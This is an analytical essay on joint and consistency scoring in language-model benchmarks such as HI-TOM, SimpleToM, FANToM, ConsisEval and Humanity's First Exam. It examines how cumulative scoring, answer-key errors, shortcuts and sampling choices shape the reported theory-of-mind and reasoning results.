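HI-TOM's joint accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the answers to all lower-order questions are also correct. GPT-4's ordinary accuracy, averaged over all five orders, was 60% on stories without deception and 56% on stories with it. Step-by-step reasoning raised the first figure to 64% and left the second unchanged. Joint accuracy fell from nearly 100% at order zero to nearly zero at order four.

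That dramatic-looking fall is in a cumulative score, which can't rise as the order increases because any story that passes at order four has already passed at order three. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly at every order, and that its answers are independent.

| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
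| Cumulative joint accuracy | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |

We can check whether higher-order questions are harder by looking at ordinary accuracy for each order. We can also divide each joint score by the one before it. Among the stories where the model got all the lower orders right, this gives the share where it also gets the next order right. In the invented example, that share is always 80%. GPT-4's ordinary accuracy was nearly perfect at order zero and fell steeply as the order increased, so the higher-order questions were harder for it.

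GPT-4 also often repeated its first-order answer at order four, which can inflate its higher-order accuracy. The two answers were the same 60% of the time, although the correct answers matched in only 22% of cases. A model that got every first-order question right and then repeated those answers at every higher order would score 22% at order four. It would score less under the cumulative rule, because the repeated answer would also have to be right at orders two and three. Joint scoring is useful here because it removes credit for answers that happen to be right.

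Deception lowered GPT-4's joint accuracy at every order above zero. When a story had four deceptive messages instead of none, the score was 32 points lower at order one, 18 at order two, 16 at order three and 11 at order four. Without deception, the fourth-order score was already too low to fall by 32 points, so the smaller drop there doesn't mean that deception matters less for deeply nested beliefs.

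Recent models do better when nested questions are short and simple. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* includes a test in which one character is wrong about a colour and a second character knows the truth. The model has to say what the second thinks the first believes. The leading models made no mistakes. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, generally passed if they had at least 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Models without that training failed at every size up to 32 billion, answering with the true colour. The researchers caution that success with one kind of wording can't show that the ability is robust.

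In the planning tasks of *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, every model did better when the goal was a physical state of the world than when it was someone's belief. The newer models did no worse on second-order beliefs than on first-order ones, so at least in that setting, going from facts to beliefs may now be harder than going from first-order to second-order beliefs.

HI-TOM's longer stories are still difficult. Chung and colleagues asked 154 questions about 30 of them. GPT-5.6-Luna got 64.9% right, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 41.6%. The researchers had about five questions per story, so they could have calculated cumulative scores, but they report only the average.

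### Mary and the mouldy crisps

In the nested questions of HI-TOM, difficulty increases with the number of minds. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, keep to one mind and ask what follows from its beliefs. In one of their 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

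- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so the model has to use its own knowledge that people can't see into a closed can. Each question is supposed to depend on the one before. Mary's behaviour follows from what she knows, and whether that behaviour was reasonable depends on both.

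Gu and colleagues score the three questions separately and average the scores. They also chart the stories by the first question a model gets wrong, with a category for stories where it gets all three right, but only for four models. They describe the all-correct share as very small for most models. For models not in the chart, the separate accuracies limit what the joint score could be.

| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement | Average | Possible joint score |
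|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% | 53.5% | 0–15% |
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% | 59.7% | 0–20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% | 60.4% | 0–39% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% | 67.7% | 3–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 79.0% | 37–66% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% | 79.7% | 39–60% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character was unaware of the problem, but it could have answered all three questions correctly for at most 40% of the stories. This is hard to see from its average of 67.7%.

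Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has a higher average than GPT-4 because it scored near chance on the judgement questions, while GPT-4 usually called the character's action unreasonable. Joint scoring wouldn't necessarily reverse their order, because a model that guesses will get every question right on some stories by luck, while a model that consistently makes the same mistake won't.

Models often seem to predict a character's behaviour using facts the character doesn't know. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. It gave the same answer after reasoning step by step, and that reasoning covered how dangerous the snake was but not whether the neighbour could see it.

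SimpleToM has no true-belief version. Nobody in its stories knows about the problem, so a program that always says "no" would get 100% on the awareness question. A longer rule (say "no", choose whatever an unsuspecting person would do, and call it reasonable) would answer all three questions correctly for every story. The low behaviour and judgement scores are still informative, because the models clearly weren't following that rule. But a high joint score in future would be hard to interpret without matched stories in which Mary has seen the mould.

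The missing version also makes the most successful remedy harder to interpret. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer to the awareness question, its accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. The model might have been able to apply what it had inferred once prompted. Chung and colleagues tried a similar reminder on Jev, a model designed to choose from a list of options. Its accuracy on 200 behaviour questions rose from 65% to 80.5% when they added the awareness question, and to 88.5% when they added Jev's answer as well. Jev made the same choices when they replaced its answer with a constant "no". On these stories, the effect of reminding a model of its own inference therefore can't be distinguished from the effect of a fixed hint that the character doesn't know.

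## Several questions about one conversation

The three questions in SimpleToM each require a different inference, whereas FANToM's six types of question all depend on who knows one particular fact. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built FANToM by having an OpenAI model write 256 conversations in which people make small talk while others come and go.

In one conversation, Kailey leaves to get a coffee. While she is away, the others talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey comes back. The model reads the whole exchange, including the part Kailey missed, and answers these questions.

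| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free-form | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
| Belief, multiple-choice | The same question, with two options | She doesn't know (the other option is that she believes it is a golden retriever) |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
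| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes/no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

The information access questions state the fact, but the model has to find it to answer the answerability questions. Kim and colleagues repeat the yes/no questions for every character, so a set has nearly eight yes/no questions on average, and a model must answer about a dozen questions correctly to pass all six types.

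The joint score has two versions. "All*" is the share of sets in which the model gets all six question types right. "All" leaves out the free-form belief question, which the human volunteers didn't answer. A program marks that question by checking whether the model's reply is closer in meaning to the right option or the wrong one.

Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it answers some questions correctly but fails others that "require the same type of ToM reasoning". The term fits some failures better than others. A model contradicts itself if it says that Kailey doesn't know the breed and then lists her among the people who do. But if it leaves Sally off the list, the mistake is about Sally, and its answer about Kailey may still be sound. Guessing also helps much less with the lists, since 16 different lists can be made from four people and only one is correct.

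### Scores in 2023

These results are for short excerpts that contain only the part where the character is away and then returns.

| | Belief, multiple-choice | Answerability, list | Information access, list | All | All* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4, June | 73.3% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4, June, step by step | 80.6% | 51.1% | 63.6% | 26.6% | 18.4% |
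| GPT-4, October, step by step | 74.7% | 40.4% | 46.4% | 14.8% | 6.8% |
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 93.4% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 53.7% | 26.5% |

The June and October results come from the same named version of GPT-4, but its All score with step-by-step reasoning fell by nearly half between them. Comparisons of newer models with GPT-4 on FANToM therefore need to specify which run they use. In June, GPT-4's step-by-step score was also lower on the full conversations than on shorter text, at 15.4% compared with 26.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the extra work of finding the relevant part.

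Some older models did much worse than guessing on the multiple-choice belief question. Text-davinci-003 chose the right option only 17.7% of the time, so it usually said the absent character knew the fact she had missed. Kim and colleagues had encouraged this mistake by giving the wrong answers more words in common with the conversation than the right ones.

GPT-4's low All* score may be largely due to having to be right about everyone in a conversation. Kim and colleagues also scored each character separately, and in June GPT-4 got every question about a given character right 53.2% of the time. If a conversation has four characters and the model's mistakes about them are independent, it would get all four right 8% of the time, almost the same as its All* score of 8.2%.

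### What the fine-tuned model learned

Flan-T5 XL, an open model from Google, had an All score of 0.1%. After Kim and colleagues trained it on some of the FANToM conversations, it passed 53.7% of sets on topics it hadn't seen, twice GPT-4's best score.

Kim and colleagues write that the trained model was comparable with people on individual question types. Their figures support this for the multiple-choice belief question, where the model scored 93.4% and people scored 93.8%, but on the list questions it scored 12 and 16 points lower than people. The researchers interpret its lower All score as a sign that coherent theory of mind is hard to achieve even with training.

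The separate scores suggest that coherence wasn't the trained model's main problem. It got every answerability question right in 55.9% of sets and every information access question right in 54.4%, so its All score couldn't have been higher than 54.4%. The All score was 53.7%, which means that when the model got all the information access questions right, it almost always got everything else right too. If the three separate scores were independent, the All score would have been only 28%. The model fell short of people because it got several things wrong in many sets.

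A model that answers consistently can still be using a shortcut. Suppose a program answers by the rule that whoever joined the conversation last doesn't know the fact and everyone else does. It would get all six question types right for Kailey's conversation and for the two other examples that Kim and colleagues print. Neither All nor All* would detect the shortcut on conversations like these, because the program gives the same answer in every format. It would fail only when the last person to join had heard the fact.

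The published scores don't show whether Flan-T5 XL learned something like this. But the test conversations came from the same generator and prompts as the training conversations, and only the topics were new. A large gain in the joint score after such training therefore shows only that the model has learned this kind of test. Evaluators would need conversations with a different structure to find out whether it has learned anything more general.

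Fine-tuning can teach a model to handle one question format but not another. A second fine-tuned model, OpenAI's small InstructGPT curie, scored about 92 out of 100 on both kinds of yes/no question, roughly level with GPT-4 at its best, but it got only 4% to 6% of the lists right and passed no sets. The requirement to answer in several formats exposed this weakness, although the separate list scores would have revealed it on their own.

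### How fair is the comparison with people?

The human score comes from 11 graduate students in computer science, who answered 32 sets, with one person per set. They got every question right in 28 sets (87.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 72% to 95%).

The students also had fewer questions to answer. Kim and colleagues didn't ask them the yes/no questions, which they considered redundant for people who had already listed the characters who knew the fact. A person passed a set by correctly answering one format of belief question and two kinds of list question, while a model also had to get nearly eight yes/no questions right. Adding questions can only lower a joint score, so this difference makes the gap between people and models look wider than it would if both had answered the same questions.

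The separate scores put limits on what GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning would have scored in June on the students' shorter sets. It would have scored at least 26.6%, because it would still pass any set it had passed if the yes/no questions were removed. It would have scored at most 51.1%, its accuracy on the harder of the two lists. It was therefore between 36 and 61 points behind people, and the published gap of 61 points is the largest possible. The same reasoning puts the fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL between 53.7% and 75%. The top of that range is inside the interval for people, so the trained model may have been closer to human performance than its All score suggests.

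We can also estimate how people would have scored on the longer sets. If they got 1% of the yes/no questions wrong, independently of their other mistakes, their score would fall from 87.5% to about 81%. If they got 2% wrong, it would fall to about 75%. They may well have done better, since someone who has just written a list of names can check it.

### When second-order questions are easier

FANToM's belief questions include first-order ones, like the one about what Kailey thinks, and second-order ones, such as "What does David think about Kailey's belief on the breed of Linda's dog?" Kim and colleagues compared scores on the two types for seven models or versions, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The second-order score was higher in 12 of the 14 comparisons; the exceptions were ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 with step-by-step reasoning. In October, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning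 got 49.1% of the first-order questions right and 63.0% of the second-order ones. The Relation Network had also scored higher on second-order than first-order false-belief questions in ToMi.

The second-order question, which asks what David thinks Kailey believes, may be only slightly harder than the first-order one. David was in the conversation while Kailey was away, so he should realise that she doesn't know the breed, and both questions have the same answer. The longer question might even help a model, because it makes clear that Kailey's belief is separate from the facts.

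This is a problem for pairing these questions by order of belief. If the first-order question were labelled easy, models would often fail only that question and would seem to lack a foundation for their second-order answers. The two questions would need different answers, as with Rosa's umbrella.

### Later models

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 64 of the short conversations. GPT-4o answered every question in a set correctly 11.1% of the time, and 40.7% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Two models trained to reason before answering, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, scored 44.4% and 37.9%. But o3-mini, also trained this way, scored 1.9% at best. A score of 1.9% seems to be one set out of about 53, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

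GPT-4o scored highest, at 54.7%, with step-by-step reasoning and a method called thought-tracing. In thought-tracing, the model works through the conversation from one character's point of view, noting what she perceived and keeping several hypotheses about what she thinks.

De Haan and colleagues reprint most of these scores and note that FANToM separates reasoning models from other models more sharply than the other benchmarks do. They suggest this is because all-correct scoring amplifies the inconsistency of models that don't reason before answering. This is plausible, but o3-mini's results don't fit it, and their table omits GPT-4o's score with step-by-step reasoning (40.7%), which is close to o1-preview's. Testing the explanation properly would require comparing joint scores with average accuracy on the same questions, and the table has no averages for FANToM.

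In 2026, Lukas Frei posted a larger re-run on the forum LessWrong. It used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, chosen to keep the benchmark's mix of conversation lengths, types of belief, and facts that the character had or hadn't heard. GPT-5.5 had the highest All score, 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60%.

Frei compares these scores with GPT-4's 12.3%, which he describes as the highest in 2023. GPT-4 had reached 26.6% with step-by-step reasoning, so the improvement is smaller than he implies, though still large. He also replaced the original marking programs with a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, because the programs could misjudge answers, particularly free-form ones. The change is sensible, but more forgiving marking could account for some of the improvement since 2023.

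GPT-5.5 still scored 20 points below the human score of 87.5%. Frei uses the original human score, so his comparison has the same bias if his sets kept the yes/no questions. If people would have scored 75% on the longer sets, the gap would be only about eight points.

Average scores for the same model are higher. In *MIMESIS* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each scored 93.0% on FANToM, while Claude Opus 5 scored 84.7%. A much smaller model, Ditto-8B, scored 94.7%, but it scored lower than GPT-5.5 on HI-TOM and on a reworded version of ToMi. The selection of questions and the marking probably differed from Frei's, so the 93.0% and the 67.4% are only roughly comparable. Still, a gap of that size is unsurprising for such long sets. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports 97.5% for a prompting method tested on 324 belief questions. That figure excludes the list questions, which were the hardest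 for models in 2023.

The FANToM results in *ABACUS* (2026) come closer to BigToM's matched stories. Each pair has two questions about the same participant. In the answerability and information access pairs, the participant knows the fact in one question and not in the other, so a model that always says "yes" fails every pair. The pairs also make it harder to pass with a fixed rule about newcomers. The reasoning model Kimi passed between 50% and 70% of pairs, depending on the type of question, and got all six questions across the three types right 35% of the time. A small model called Kev, answering directly, passed 20% to 26% of pairs, about the rate expected from guessing between two options. The six-question sets differ from the original sets, so the 35% shouldn't be compared with Frei's All scores.

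### Late arrivals, cautious lists and a mistaken greeting

Frei describes two kinds of mistake in the re-run. One is failing to account for a character's late arrival. For example, Nathaniel joins a conversation after Josue has described volunteering in a village in Ecuador, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated the story as known to the whole group, including Nathaniel. *Mind the Perspective* describes a similar error, in which a model treats someone who heard only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

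The other is to require too much proof that a character knows something. Tatianna joins a conversation about support networks and explains how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Frei judged GPT-5.5's answer too cautious, because Cash had heard Jada respond to Tatianna's story. He found that models often left people off lists because they required too much proof.

The balance of errors may have shifted since 2023, when models more often added people who didn't know the fact than left out people who did. Even then, step-by-step reasoning reduced wrong additions and, for most models, increased omissions. Either error makes a list wrong, so the All score doesn't show which error occurred.

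Some apparent mistakes are open to dispute. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena then leaves, and later Nina comes in and says she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she doesn't, because she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that he believes she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, who was there.

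Frei thinks the model's answer is not obviously wrong, and it is arguably the better one. The question is about what Collin believes, and his greeting is the best evidence of who he thinks he is talking to. The confusion may come from the prompt that Kim and colleagues used to generate the conversations. It described each joining character as one who "comes back after leaving the conversation", which could explain why Nina announces a return. Kim and colleagues had crowdworkers check the multiple-choice belief answers and removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as faulty, but they don't mention a similar check of the lists or the yes/no answers.

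One such answer fails the whole set. In the discussion below the post, a reader argued that failures like this may come from identifying the people in the conversation differently, not from failing to track what they know. Frei agreed and suggested that benchmarks might need to evaluate the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer. That would help in Collin's case, where the model gave a good reason. It is less reliable in general because, as de Haan and colleagues point out, a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what led to its answer. Having Collin greet Nina by her own name would be a simpler fix for this item.

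## Easy and hard pairs in mathematics, code and everyday questions

FANToM's questions all depend on one fact, but none of them contains the work of another. ConsisEval, a benchmark from 2024, pairs questions on exactly that basis. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that can solve a hard problem can also solve an easier one. They therefore required the steps, knowledge or abilities behind each easy question to be a proper subset of those behind its hard partner, so that the hard question needs everything the easy one does and something more. One of their pairs goes like this:

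- **Easy:** John has two houses, and each has three bedrooms. How many bedrooms are there? (Six.)
- **Hard:** Each of those bedrooms has two windows. How many windows are there? (12.)

The easy questions came from three existing benchmarks.

| Domain | Source of the easy questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, school word problems (only those that take three steps) | 298 |
| Code | HumanEval, short Python functions that a program checks by running tests | 164 |
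| Instruction following | IFEval, writing tasks with rules a program can check (only those with one rule) | 270 |

GPT-4 wrote several harder versions of each question. Human annotators picked the best one, checked its answer and whether it was harder than the original, and revised it where necessary.

The subset rule is loose, because a shared ability can count in place of a shared step. In another pair, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears. The easy question asks how many fruits he has. The hard one adds oranges and apples, gives a price for each kind of fruit, and asks for the total value. Both require calculating the number of pears, but only the easy one requires adding the pears to the bananas, so a model could answer the hard question correctly and still get that sum wrong.

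The easy and hard prompts overlap more closely in the instruction-following pairs. One easy prompt asks for a children's riddle without commas, and the hard version also requires at least six sentences. Any riddle that passes the hard prompt would also pass the easy one. A model that fails only the easy prompt has therefore shown, in its answer to the hard one, that it can write a riddle without commas.

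### From repeated answers to a consistency score

Yang and colleagues assume that a model has a fixed chance of answering each question correctly. Let P(a<sub>i</sub>) be its chance on the easy question in pair i, and P(b<sub>i</sub>) its chance on the hard one. The joint score J is the average of P(a<sub>i</sub>) × P(b<sub>i</sub>) over all pairs, and the accuracy on hard questions, b, is the average of P(b<sub>i</sub>). The consistency score (CS) is the chance that the easy answer is right, given that the hard one is:

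CS = Σ P(a<sub>i</sub>)P(b<sub>i</sub>) / Σ P(b<sub>i</sub>) = J / b

The joint score equals ab plus the covariance, so dividing by b gives:

CS = a + covariance / b

On the code pairs, GPT-4 Turbo got 85.5% of the easy questions and 80.8% of the hard ones right, and its consistency score was 88.1%. Its joint score was therefore 0.808 × 0.881, or about 71%, compared with an average accuracy of 83% and an independence prediction of 69%. The covariance was 2.1 points, and dividing it by 0.808 gives the 2.6 points by which the consistency score exceeded easy accuracy.

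For a single run through the 164 code pairs, these figures imply roughly the following counts.

| | Hard question right | Hard question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy question right** | 117 | 23 |
| **Easy question wrong** | 16 | 8 |

ConsisEval was designed to find failures like the 16 pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo answered only the hard question correctly. But the model may have been able to answer some or all of those easy questions. If it had had the same 85.5% chance of answering each easy question correctly, random errors would have produced about 19 such pairs.

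To tell slips from persistent failures, we would need to count the pairs in which the model was really less likely to answer the easy question correctly than the hard one. Yang and colleagues tried a count like this but gave up because it took too many samples when the two probabilities were close. They also read some mathematics pairs in which GPT-4 did better on the hard question. In one, it reached the right answer to the easy question but then took an unnecessary step, apparently distracted by an irrelevant detail. In another, it used Thursday's dancing time in a calculation about Tuesday. These look more like careless mistakes than missing skills, although Yang and colleagues say the deeper causes are unclear.

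The sampling method also affects the scores. Small models answered every question 20 times. To save money on the large and commercial models, Yang and colleagues sampled three answers and, if none was right, kept sampling until they got a right answer or reached 20 attempts. This overstates a model's chance of success on questions it rarely gets right. A true 10% chance would be estimated at about 18% on average, while a true 80% chance would be almost unaffected. The shortcut therefore matters little for GPT-4 Turbo but may inflate the scores of weaker models with 70 billion parameters.

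### Two scores that reward different things

The joint score is the consistency score multiplied by accuracy on the hard questions. A weak model can therefore have a low joint score but a high consistency score, as two of Meta's models do on the code pairs.

| | Easy | Hard | Average | Joint score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.5% | 80.8% | 83% | 71% | 88.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 41.7% | 48% | 30% | 71.4% |
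| Llama2-70B | 34.5% | 20.7% | 28% | 15% | 74.7% |

Llama3-8B solved twice as many hard questions as Llama2-70B and solved both questions in nearly twice as many pairs, yet its consistency score was three points lower. The gap in consistency may be due to chance, since Llama2-70B solved only about 34 hard questions per run. Still, the consistency score would be a poor guide for choosing between these two models for coding.

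The consistency score can fall when a model learns another correct answer. The invented model got six of ten hard questions right and had both answers right in five pairs, so its consistency score is 5/6, or 83%. If it then memorises the answer to a hard question whose easy partner it can't solve, its average rises from 70% to 75% and its joint score stays at 50%, but its consistency score drops to 5/7, or 71%. If it instead memorises the missing easy answer in the pair where it had solved only the hard question, its consistency score rises to 100%.

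Models may have seen the easy questions in training, but the hard versions were new. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4's training data included about 25% of HumanEval. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the easy questions in training could have made the models look more consistent than they were. It would also have raised their joint scores.

### The relative consistency score

A consistency score of 88% might be impressive for one model and poor for another with higher easy accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore also report where each score falls between two bounds:

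relative consistency score = (CS − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

The lower bound assumes that success on the easy question is independent of success on the hard one, so the consistency score equals easy accuracy, a. The upper bound assumes that the model's chance of answering correctly is higher on every easy question than on its hard partner by the same amount, a − b, where b is hard accuracy. For GPT-4 Turbo on code, the bounds were 85.5% and 93.0%, so its score of 88.1% was 34.8% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. Llama2-70B's bounds were 34.5% and 83.8%, and its relative score, measured the same way, was 81.5%.

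The upper bound can be rewritten as a + Var(P(b<sub>i</sub>))/b, where the variance measures how much the model's chances differ from one hard question to another. The relative score then simplifies to the covariance divided by that variance, which is the slope of a line that predicts a model's chance on an easy question from its chance on the hard partner. GPT-4 Turbo's relative score of 34.8% means that when its chance on a hard question was ten points higher, its chance on the easy partner tended to be about 3.5 points higher.

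Neither bound is a strict limit. A model could score below the lower bound if it tended to fail the easy partners of the hard questions it solved. The upper bound can assume an accuracy above 100%. GPT-4 Turbo's easy accuracy was 4.7 points above its hard accuracy, so if it always got a hard question right, the upper bound would assume it got the easy partner right 104.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues chose these bounds because the strict mathematical ones were sometimes close to 0% and 100%, too far apart to be useful.

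A low relative score for a strong model is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency. In the paper's own test on Llama3-8B, the relative score needed about 15 samples per question to settle, but GPT-4 Turbo usually had only three. With so few samples, random variation makes the model's chances of solving the hard questions look more spread out than they are, which lowers the relative score. The measure can also be fragile. On the mathematics pairs, Claude 3 Opus solved 96.5% of the easy problems and 93.7% of the hard ones, yet its relative score was 0.6%, with bounds only 1.6 points apart.

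### Stronger models and harder training examples

Among the 19 models that Yang and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score across the three domains, 92.2%. Llama3-70B and Claude 3 Opus were within half a point, and the lowest score was 51.0%. On code, in about 90% of pairs of models, the model that solved more hard questions also had the higher consistency score.

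Some of this relationship comes from the formula itself, because easy accuracy is the first term of the consistency score and models that solve more hard questions usually solve more easy ones. The relative score subtracts easy accuracy, and on code GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had the two lowest values. For the reasons above, that doesn't show that strong models are less consistent either. It is safer to conclude that the strongest models of 2024 were less likely to fail the easy partner of a hard question they had solved, mainly because they failed fewer easy questions overall.

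Yang and colleagues cite Claude 3 Opus as an exception because it beat GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics but had a lower consistency score (96.6% versus 96.8%). The difference in consistency is less than one pair.

They also tested whether harder training examples help. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on sets of 2,500 GSM8K problems with different mixes of easy and hard problems, and repeated each run three times. Both the consistency score and the relative score generally rose with the share of hard problems, although a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard problems alone. Worked examples of hard problems in the prompt also led to higher consistency than examples of easy ones. The rise in the relative score suggests that the model wasn't just getting more easy questions right. But these results come from one small model from 2024, and hard problems may help less when a model has already trained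 on millions of them.

### The same effect in later studies

Later studies often treat the inconsistency as established. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), for example, cites the ConsisEval results and looks for a representation of difficulty inside the models. It reports that pushing this representation towards "easy" made answers shorter and more accurate. That is consistent with the case in which GPT-4 reached the right answer and then made it wrong with an extra step, though it doesn't show that the two have the same cause.

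In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models had trouble with a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, but didn't begin to fail at the Tower of Hanoi until it reached a size that takes 255. These puzzles aren't nested. One short rule generates every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires searching for legal moves, so the number of moves is a poor guide to which puzzle is harder.

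Counting reasoning steps can be just as misleading when the questions are unrelated. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) labelled 406 questions about Indian financial regulation easy, medium or hard by the number of steps. Accuracy fell steadily across the three levels for only three of 12 models, and the researchers blamed the labels. ConsisEval built each hard question from a particular easy one, which evidently produced a more dependable order, since every model did worse on the hard questions in all three domains.

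Two other studies measured the opposite failure, in which a model can do the parts but not the whole. *AgentCoMa* (2025) combined a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. Models could usually do both steps separately but often failed the combined question. This gap was as large for models trained to reason as for the others, and people without special expertise showed almost none. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found failures of this kind in 33% to 48% of its families of mathematics problems, depending on the model. The range fell to 24% to 37% after excluding failures that the researchers traced to marking errors.

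The consistency score can't reflect this failure, because it includes only pairs in which the hard answer was right. The joint score counts both failures the same way, so researchers who want to know which has become more common need all four counts, as in the table for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Sixteen right answers to simple questions

Humanity's First Exam tests whether the models of late 2026 answer simple questions reliably. In one prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a photograph of a neon sign. In another, it must count the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

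Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on a benchmark of 136 question families. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

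Under this rule, the five best models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they could answer the prompts but didn't always do so. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

The top five models were right about 97% of the time on a single try and passed an average of 85.8% of whole families, a smaller drop than we might expect from such a strict rule. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in a few families. An error rate of 2.2% is about 0.35 mistakes per 16 answers, and if these all fall in the 7.6% of families that it failed, each failed family has between four and five mistakes on average.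 With independent mistakes, the average would have been little more than one. Astra therefore seems to have had real trouble with a small number of tasks.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks as its errors accumulate. With 97% accuracy and independent errors, a model would fail most tasks of 23 steps. But average accuracy doesn't reliably predict accuracy on any single task, where the model may be almost perfectly reliable or wrong a quarter of the time.

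If a model works out the number of windows in John's houses but not the number of bedrooms, we have reason to doubt how it reached the number of windows, because finding the number of bedrooms is an easier step towards it. The four prompts in a Humanity's First Exam family are not ordered by difficulty, and none is a step towards another. A failure on one of them shows that the model's performance changes with the wording, the picture or the attempt, but it gives no reason to doubt the model's success on harder questions.

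Joint scores from the two benchmarks aren't comparable either, because a family requires 16 right answers and a pair requires only two. The family score also doesn't separate a model that always fails one variation from a model that fails each variation once in four attempts, since both would fail the family. Separate scores for repeats of one prompt and for single attempts at all four variations would distinguish them.

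Many of the failures have little to do with reasoning. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Prompts with images make up 58% of the benchmark, so a model with poor visual perception can have a low family score even if it is reliable on text.

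The prompts are also unrepresentative of everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. Because the questions were chosen for giving models trouble, models probably do better on simple questions in general.

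People also make mistakes on these questions. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but Faisal reports that their accuracy on a single attempt averaged 90.8%, below that of the best models. The raters didn't have to give 16 right answers, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%. ConsisEval has no human results. Yang and colleagues reason that people's consistency should in theory be 100%, apart from carelessness, but carelessness may account for most human mistakes on simple questions.

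## Checking for distortions and reporting the result

Test writers make careless mistakes too, and a single wrong answer in the key can make a model lose credit for a whole set. Anyone using a joint score should therefore check the answer key, the marking and how the questions were put to the model.

### Wrong answers in the key

*Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, the 2025 audit of ToMi and FauxPas-EAI, has the most useful figures. The auditors generated 100 new ToMi stories with the original program and checked all 600 questions by hand. They found that the key was wrong for 50 questions, spread over 24 stories. (The paper's text puts this at about 0.8%, but 50 out of 600 is 8.3%.)

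A model that reasoned perfectly would therefore score about 92% by question and 76% by story. If each of the 50 errors had fallen in a different story, its joint score would have been 50%.

Many of ToMi's errors are in its second-order questions, as *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) had already pointed out. In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), You, Wang and colleagues checked 1,998 of these questions with a program that tracks what each character saw. The program agreed with the answer key on all 550 questions that ToMi marks as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68% of the other 1,448. If the program is always right, the key is wrong on about 460 questions, which is 7.7% of that test set and close to the audit's 8.3%.

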